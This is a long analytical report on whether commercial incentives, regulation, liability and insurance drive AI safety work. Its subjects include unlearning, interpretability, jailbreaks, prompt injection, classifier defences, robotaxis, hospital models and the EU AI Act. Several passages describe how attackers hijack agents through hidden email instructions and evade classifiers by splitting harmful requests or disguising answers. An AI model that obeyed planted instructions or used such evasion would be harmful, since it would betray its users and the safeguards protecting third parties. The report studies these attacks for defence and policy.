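The last row comes from work by Shone and Dunlap on "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They examined several methods on public models trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that sells such a model has little to gain from this discovery, because its ordinary customers never wanted the knowledge, its test results already look good, and a real fix could be expensive. The economic argument implies that companies will neglect this kind of interpretability research, but this study came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

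Recruitment and reputation are further motives. Amodei's essay invited researchers to apply to Anthropic's interpretability team, which fits Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that skilled applicants notice this work even if customers don't. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more themselves. Mortgage lenders would be obvious customers because they have a legal duty to give reasons.

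That challenge fits poorly with the idea that companies hold back research for fear of helping rivals, as does the decision by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to publish their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models. Anthropic may expect to gain more from a safer industry, or from its reputation, than it loses when others copy the method. It may also care about the risks themselves. We can't tell from publication alone which of these motives a company has, and it can have all of them at once.

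### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can test the published tool on an open model, but nobody outside Anthropic can independently check that the tool found unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6, or recalculate the 43% for Mythos 5.2. Probes in Gemini are just as hard to verify, because a user whose request is blocked can't tell whether a probe, a language model or a list of forbidden words blocked it.

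Outside assessors with access to a company's systems could help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations were credible choices and welcomed the voluntary programme. He agreed, however, that it did not meet Altman's promise.

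Goodfire may be the best equipped of the four assessors to examine a model's internals, because it is the only one whose main business is interpretability. Its position is awkward, though, because OpenAI considered buying it a few months earlier and Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, is one of its investors. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and arrangements for publication. Readers will have better grounds to trust the assessments if an assessor publishes a finding that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

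## Are deployed systems protected against attacks and ready for new environments?

Outsiders can test robustness without access to a model's internals, for example by attacking a chatbot or watching whether a driverless car stops. The public evidence on robustness is therefore better than the evidence on interpretability. It only partly fits the economic argument that companies will protect their customers before anyone else, because some of the strongest protection in use is against biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be customers.

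### When few attackers could reach the models

Before chatbots became popular, most companies were poorly prepared for attacks on their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, ranging from very large companies to non-profits and government bodies. According to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their machine learning systems. All but two of the organisations relied on existing toolkits or rented services instead of building their systems from scratch. This made it less clear who was responsible for securing them.

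The 2026 paper also cites a survey that attributed practitioners' low awareness to companies putting functionality first. But companies may have had good reason not to worry much. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that a firm's defences depended on how exposed it was and whether it expected to be a target. Incidents were less common than in ordinary computer security. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) suggested that concern was low because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. For example, a factory that uses a model to predict when its machines will break down would waste money on expensive defences if nobody outside could query the model.

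This reasoning doesn't apply to companies that sell chatbots and agents. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, and an agent that manages a mailbox reads messages from strangers.

Two kinds of attack matter most for these products. In a jailbreak, a user gets around a model's safeguards, mostly harming other people. In a prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Prompt injection usually harms the customer, who can complain, cancel or switch to a rival.

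### How often attackers hijack agents

Public competitions provide the largest samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks the user typed directly. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then selected a set of attacks and allowed repeated tries of each. After ten tries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

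In the later competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts across 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. We can't treat the fall from 27% to 3% as progress, because the first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of individual attempts.

A low success rate per attack can also be misleading, because attackers can try repeatedly. In the later competition, 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500.

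Real attempts aren't independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show. VentureBeat took them from Anthropic's system card, which listed results by environment and number of attempts:

| Environment | Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
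| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to pass a 78.6% success rate. The attackers needed about 200, which suggests that some scenarios were very easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed. A firm choosing an agent therefore learns little from one average and needs the figure for the environment in which its agent will work.

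Results have since improved. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In its September system card, Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

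Progress hasn't been steady, though. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It criticises Anthropic for disclosing this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and points to similar regressions reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. But on the Gray Swan test, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8, with attackers succeeding 2.6% of the time. Whether a model has improved depends on the test and on the older model chosen for comparison.

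Customers want agents that strangers can't control, and developers are working on the problem. They haven't solved it mainly because it is technically difficult. An agent has to read strangers' text to do its job, and it receives that text in the same form as its owner's instructions, so it can confuse the two. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, the attack that exploits this confusion, might never be fully solved.

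A business can reduce the damage from attacks without waiting for a solution. Anthropic points out that agents are exposed when they can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A firm could let its agent summarise email but require a person's approval before it sends any. The firm has to weigh this protection against the time the agent would otherwise save.

### How long it takes experts to break the safeguards

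The most informative measure of protection against jailbreaks is how long an expert needs to find one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI systems in partnership with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of malicious requests, in every system they had examined. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

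But breaking safeguards had become harder. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new technique.

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break will stop many casual users, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but they won't stop a determined group with expert help. The work may also be needed only once, because others can reuse a published jailbreak. The 10-minute result shows how quick an attack becomes once the technique is public and the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. AISI passes its findings to the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses.

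The time a jailbreak takes also depends heavily on the subject. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's training to refuse and switch off any monitoring around it, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

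Hacking is now among the better defended subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI strengthened these defences again for GPT-6 Astra, released later that year. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of attempts to jailbreak the model for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, but an attacker can try many prompts, so jailbreaking the model doesn't necessarily take five times as long.

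Expert time may also become a less reliable measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Classifiers that screen conversations

Developers train models to refuse malicious requests, but some still get through. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests to a coding agent when no extra safeguards were running. To catch the rest, developers add classifiers, separate programs that screen the conversation and can block an answer. Classifiers are the best-documented protection against jailbreaks in commercial use.

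Anthropic described the first version of its classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checked the user's message and another the model's answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers got past this version. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through benign text, or have the model answer in disguised language. The message and the answer could each look harmless to a classifier that checked only one of them.

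The obvious fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the message that prompted it. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute in two steps. They first put a lighter classifier in front, so that the exchange classifier read only suspicious exchanges. They then replaced the lighter classifier with an activation probe, which adds almost no compute. Another probe helps the exchange classifier, which is a language model, make the final decision.

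Anthropic paid people to attack the successive designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of them:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, with the exchange classifier at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | About 67 |
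| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Cheap classifier first, then an expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | About 19 |
| Probe first, then a probe and a language model | Part of over 1,700 hours of testing | Lowest rate of the four | Under 2.5 |

The counts are too small to prove that each step was an improvement. At the original rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The third design's result is better evidence of improvement, because attackers found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, compared with the 10 or 11 expected at the original rate.

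Nobody in the programme found an attack on the final design that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a strong result, but it doesn't guarantee that the design will resist every attack. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third design.

In the third design, the first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passes on only about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges with it alone takes 300 units. Using both stages takes 130 units, 100 for the first and 30 for the second. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute was the best way to save more.

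Sharma and colleagues estimated that the original classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this limited how widely Anthropic could use them. The final design's saving of more than 40 times is relative to the exchange classifier, not the original system. If the version of the original that Cunningham and colleagues compared against also added 23%, the exchange classifier would have added about 35% and the final design less than 1%.

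Refusals fell as well. The original classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the new ones flagged 0.05% in a trial that ran them alongside the product without blocking anyone. The rate of wrongful refusals must be lower still, since some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful.

These methods have spread beyond one company. OpenAI combines refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations. Google has used probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Anthropic published its method in enough detail to help competitors, which is a clear example of a spillover. But AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, which means that many companies haven't used the published work.

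### Who pays for false alarms?

Blocking questions about biological weapons costs AI companies fairly little revenue because few customers have a good reason to ask them. But a strict classifier for hacking questions will block many paying customers, because people who defend computer systems look for the same weaknesses as people who attack them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged in June that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, because the company had tuned them cautiously in order to release the model quickly. On average, they triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session may contain many exchanges, so we can't compare this directly with the 0.05% for weapons, but the interruption is clearly far larger.

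When the safeguards trigger, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software developer's blog, paddo (2026) calculates that this lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding benchmark by 5.1 points relative to the less restricted Mythos 5.1, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

Falling back to the older model can also weaken a customer's protection. Anthropic's tests for prompt injection include this fallback, and according to paddo, every successful attack in its tests of Fable 5.1 took place on the fallback model. So a safeguard that protects outsiders from a dangerous customer may sometimes move an innocent customer's task to an agent that is easier to hijack. A better fallback model would fix this, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to provide one.

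Anthropic has reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, which interrupts defensive work less often than Fable 5 did at launch but more often than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 lets all users search for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from.

These interruptions burden customers but mainly protect strangers' computers. That alone should push a company towards weaker safeguards, but two things pushed Anthropic towards stronger ones.

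After a jailbreak of Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model. Unusually, this penalized the developer quickly and directly for a failure that mainly threatened outsiders. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked this jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

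The second was access to a larger market. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The classifier therefore plays a similar role to the reliability that Critch argued technology companies need before they can release products. But customers decide whether a delivery robot works well enough to buy, while governments and the company's own policy set the standard for a model that could help hackers.

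### Protecting customers and protecting outsiders

In February 2026, a stranger could still often take control of a computer-using agent, but getting help with biological weapons from the best-defended chatbots already took hours of expert work. If companies cared only about what customers would pay for, hijackings should be rarer and help with weapons easier to get.

This doesn't show that companies value outsiders more than customers. A company can use a classifier to block almost every question about making a biological weapon without losing many sales, but an agent that refused to read strangers' emails would be useless. Biological weapons are also frightening enough to threaten a company's reputation and lead to new laws.

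A better test compares different harms to outsiders, because the customer's interest in preventing them is much the same. Davies's two times, 5 hours and 10 minutes, came from the same model, so the developer had the skill to protect people better from the second group of harms but had not done so. AISI attributes differences in protection mostly to how much effort and money companies put into defences, but also notes that some subjects are harder to block without stopping legitimate use. Both explanations probably apply. A request for a persuasive message to a pensioner could come from a charity or a swindler, and a classifier may be unable to tell which. But that ambiguity would not excuse a failure to block plainly malicious requests, which AISI has also seen answered directly.

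The economic argument therefore fits everyday harms to outsiders better than it fits catastrophes. A scam victim can rarely trace the loss to a chatbot, and one more scam won't lead to export controls.

### Driverless cars in new cities

New environments cause failures even without an attacker. Small accidental changes, such as a different data format, rarely disrupted the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, but moving a self-driving car to another city changes the roads, the weather and other drivers' habits at once.

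Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can't sell rides in a city until its cars can cope there. Its expansion in 2026 went in stages:

- **July:** Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*.
- **August:** California's regulator approved service in San Diego and Sacramento and a larger area around San Francisco and Los Angeles, as Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reports.
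- **September:** Waymo began to open driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. This brought its service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
- **October:** In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride.

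Companies stand to earn a lot from each new environment their systems can handle. By September, Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles and provided over 500,000 rides a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). That averages about 36,000 rides per city, or 125 per vehicle. If each ride brought in $20 (an invented figure), an average city would bring in about $37 million a year. Competition from Amazon's Zoox, which was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego, adds to the pressure.

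Under these conditions, a company will pay for research on robustness without encouragement, as Critch predicted. It may even pay for difficult cases. Waymo opened in Denver, which has snowy winters that a car trained in San Francisco would not have encountered. But it opened in September, when the weather is mild, so the first winter of public service will be a better test.

Commercial success doesn't show whether the cars are safe enough for everyone else on the road. Reliable brakes protect both passengers and cyclists, but a faster turn can save the passenger a minute while putting a pedestrian at slightly more risk. To measure that risk, we would need injuries per mile to people outside the car, compared with the rate for human drivers on the same roads, rather than the number of rides. Waymo needs approval in California, which gives outsiders some influence they wouldn't have over an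 ordinary sale.

### Hospital models on unfamiliar patients

When a model's failures are hard to see, hospitals may buy one that works poorly. The best-known case is a model from Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients. It was much worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients than Epic had reported, and it missed most of the patients who developed sepsis.

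A model can become less useful at a new site even if nothing about it changes. Suppose that a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients. The first hospital has 100 cases per 1,000 patients, and the second has only 20:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
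| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

At the second hospital, six out of seven alarms would be false, and nurses might start to ignore them. In practice, the 80% and the 10% can also change, because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and when they order tests. A good result at one hospital is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system at another.

Many hospitals don't test the accuracy of predictive models on their own patients. In a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 and summarised by Healthcare Dive, 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. So about a quarter of all US hospitals used predictive models without checking their accuracy locally.

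A later government survey has higher figures. ASTP (2025), a data brief from the US health department's technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. HIT Consultant reports from the same survey that 82% evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures don't show that testing increased, because a hospital might evaluate a model without using its own patients' data. ASTP also notes that most hospitals evaluated some models, but fewer evaluated all or most of them.

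Resources explain some of the gap. Hospitals with high operating margins and members of larger hospital groups were more likely to test locally. Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to do so, probably because building and testing require similar skills. But nearly four in five hospitals used models from the supplier of their electronic records, according to Fierce Healthcare, and 24% used no others. The hospitals least able to check a model therefore probably depend most on its seller.

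Small hospitals also see too few cases in a trial to measure a model's performance precisely. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases on average and a hospital sees 20 cases during its trial, the model will typically catch between 14 and 18 of them. A model that catches only 60% on average will typically catch between 10 and 14, so a result of 14 would fit either model. The supplier could get a much more precise estimate by combining results from hundreds of hospitals, but it has little reason to look for a result that could hurt sales.

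The incentives to find and fix faults are weak at each stage. Patients bear the harm but don't choose the software. A hospital can't leave its records supplier without replacing much more than a sepsis model. If one hospital pays for a careful test and persuades the supplier to fix a fault, every other customer benefits for free, so the spillover problem affects testing as well as the invention of new methods.

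### Weak incentives or hard problems?

We can often distinguish weak incentives from technical difficulty by looking at the companies that would gain most from a solution. If a company with strong motives and a large budget still can't solve a problem, more pressure alone probably won't solve it. If the company solves the problem for one group of people but not for another, incentives are a more likely cause.

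By this test, private incentives appear to produce enough robustness for a driverless taxi to operate in a new city, but not necessarily as much safety as pedestrians would choose. Prompt injection is mainly a technical problem. Developers have quickly made their agents more resistant to it in some environments, but nobody can yet promise customers that an agent will ignore every malicious instruction. Open-weight models are vulnerable partly because nobody knows how to attach safeguards that a determined user can't remove, and partly because developers chose to release the weights.

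The case that commercial incentives are too weak is strongest in hospitals, where the missing work is mostly ordinary testing that statisticians already know how to do. It is also fairly strong for jailbreaks that enable everyday harm to third parties. Companies can no longer easily blame computing costs for those jailbreaks if good classifiers now add only about 1% to the cost of running a model. If companies extend these classifiers to plainly malicious requests about fraud or harassment, and experts start to need hours to break those safeguards too, cost was probably the obstacle. If experts can still get such requests answered in 10 minutes, the more likely reason is that no paying customers are asking for protection.

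## Do law, liability, insurance and public funding change what companies adopt?

When customers give a company too little reason to make its systems safer, governments can require the work or fund the research, courts can make the company pay for harm, and insurers can charge careful companies less. The clearest effect so far comes from an old, narrow American law that requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so they need models and tools that can produce those reasons. The European Union has adopted much broader requirements for transparency and robustness, but these don't apply yet.

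### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable conditions that could affect them. But they need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system explains nothing may have little to add. The instructions are for the organisation using the system, such as a bank, not its customers, though a separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them.

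Article 15 covers both kinds of robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment. They must also resist outsiders who try to manipulate them, for instance with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so the rule should also apply when conditions change after the sale. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital upgrading its X-ray machine.

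Uncertainty quantification gets the weakest support, since neither article mentions calibration or abstention. If a system is right 85% of the time but states 99% confidence in every answer, its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 85%. The duty to help organisations interpret the output might require the provider to warn them about the confidence figure, but the provider could do so in the instructions without correcting the figure.

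These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, companies can only prepare for Articles 13 and 15, so nobody can yet measure the effect of enforcement.

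### Standards for the paperwork came first

The articles require an "appropriate" level of robustness without saying how much that is. Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then they had completed one of the standards that give this presumption:

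| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Transparency | EN 18229-2 | In development |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | Draft submitted for public comment on 7 May 2026 |

The dates come from Digital Policy Alert, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the German standards body DIN's project pages for accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the transparency standard among those in development.

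A company could comply with the finished standard, EN 18286, without improving its model. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. For example, a company could keep excellent records of how it approved a model that fails on a new scanner. Good records may help engineers find that failure sooner, but the company still has to look for it. The robustness standard will matter more, because it could specify what the company has to test.

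Haste could weaken that standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies may, as an exceptional measure, skip the formal vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well. They would then address the comments in the next version. The people who write these documents will largely decide how robust AI systems must be, so it matters who they are and what they argue for. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

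Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July changes only postponed the problem. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. Their reaction suggests that compliance would have cost them money, but it doesn't show whether they would have spent it on better models or on more documentation.

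A fair test would compare systems just inside the high-risk category with similar ones just outside it, before and after December 2027. If the regulated systems lose less accuracy at new sites and resist more attacks, the law will have improved them. The critics will have a strong case if the only change is longer instructions.

### How lenders explain a refusal

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

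For a simple scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, the commentary suggests two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Here is an invented example, for a lender that requires 200 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average among those who just qualified | Average among all applicants |
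|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 65 | 58 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 | 48 | 56 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 42 | 44 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 45 | 47 |
| **Total** | **150** | **200** | **205** |

The applicant lost the most points on late payments (25) when compared with people who barely qualified, but on the share of the credit limit used (26) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are legitimate, so the "main reason" depends on which comparison someone chooses, even when the model is fully readable.

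A complex model doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each detail about an applicant, so many developers explain its predictions with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published in 2017. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's details in every possible order, and averages how much each detail changes the result. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 10% and this applicant's is 30%. If SHAP adds income first, income raises the risk to 14% and debt then raises it to 30%. If it adds debt first, debt raises the risk to 18% and income then raises it to 30%. Income therefore contributes an average of 8 percentage points (4 in one order and 12 in the other) and debt contributes 12, which together account for the 20-point difference.

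This law has created lasting demand for explanation methods and readable models, which is among the clearest effects on adoption in this field. But it doesn't require lenders to understand a model's whole computation, so it does little to encourage mechanistic interpretability. It also doesn't require them to calibrate the model or test it on applicants unlike those in its training data.

Lenders can also comply while explaining little. According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can list "length of credit history" without saying how much longer it would need to be. FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies and some open-source ones. Some reliably identified what drove a refusal, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. A lawful notice can therefore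 be misleading, and the applicant can't tell it from an accurate one.

### Medical devices and the approval of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a similar approach to safety-critical machine learning in general, in which makers show that a system is safe enough before broad use instead of leaving regulators to investigate after an accident. It also concludes that government guidance on AI, despite real progress, can't by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

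Requiring makers to present evidence that a device works before they can sell it rewards robustness, but how much it rewards robustness to new hospitals depends on where the evidence comes from. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. The makers of 126 devices had used only data that had already been collected, and the summaries for 93 did not report a test at more than one site. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but hospitals deciding what to buy had only the summaries.

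Regulation can also discourage companies from improving their models. If a maker needs a new review each time it retrains a model, it may leave a mediocre model alone. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In the plan, a maker could describe how it will retrain the model for a new type of scanner and what accuracy the new version must reach. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. This makes it easier to deal with distribution shift, although a maker with no commercial reason to retrain may still not do so.

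US law also gives developers of some medical software a reason to show its reasoning. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. But software that qualifies also avoids the FDA's review of whether it works, which is risky if the explanation doesn't reflect the model's real computation.

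### Making companies pay for harm

Liability makes accidents more expensive, and companies can choose how to prevent them, so in principle it rewards research on uncertainty, interpretability and robustness. In practice the amounts can be tiny. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline would have to lose more than 1,200 such cases a year to pay C$1 million. Embarrassing headlines about the case probably did more than the award to persuade other companies to check their chatbots.

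The legal standard matters as well as the amount of damages. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. If no chatbot provider shows users a calibrated confidence figure, a court is unlikely to find one careless for leaving it out. A negligence rule can therefore push companies that lag behind towards normal practice without giving the leaders much reason to improve. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented.

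The EU is making liability stricter for some harms. From 9 December 2026, new rules are due to treat software as a product and make its maker liable for injuries caused by defects, even if the maker wasn't careless. A court can presume a defect exists if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. That should strengthen the case for interpretability, because a company that understands its model is better placed to rebut the presumption. It is too early to know whether companies will respond by studying their models or by spending more on legal defence.

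### Why insurance might pay for safety research

Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. It also gives the insurer a reason to prevent those accidents. The insurer can inspect the company, charge more for a riskier system, refuse cover, or fund safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

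Trout's argument depends on the spillovers and high upfront cost of exploratory safety research. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would reduce expected accident losses by $10 million at each of five companies. A company that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, but the five together would save $50 million, for a net gain of $20 million.

An insurer covering all five would pay for those accidents, so it would also save $50 million and have a reason to fund the project. Five insurers with one client each would have no more reason to fund it than the companies do. An insurer that paid for the research might lose its client to a rival that used the results and charged less. A client might also drop its cover once the risk had fallen. Trout therefore wants the law to make insurance compulsory, and the market to be concentrated enough for one insurer to gain from everyone's safety.

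He does not think an insurance mandate is necessary for ordinary errors. Hallucinations keep AI out of high-stakes work such as core banking, so a company that solved them would win a lot of business. If he is right, a mandate would add little to research on uncertainty. He expects companies to neglect research on rare catastrophes, and thinks a mandate would probably help work on the control of untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and "possibly mechanistic interpretability". An insurer would not pay for speculative new kinds of AI that have no bearing on its clients' current products.

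### A mandate that could work, and one that wouldn't

The details of the mandate largely determine whether any of this happens. Trout compares two designs:

| | Likely to achieve little | More promising |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
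| Maximum payout | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the major threats |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including the company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers that the company doesn't own |

The last row matters because large companies often own an insurer whose only client is the parent company. If a mandate allowed coverage from such an insurer, the biggest developers would in effect insure themselves, and no outside insurer would examine their models.

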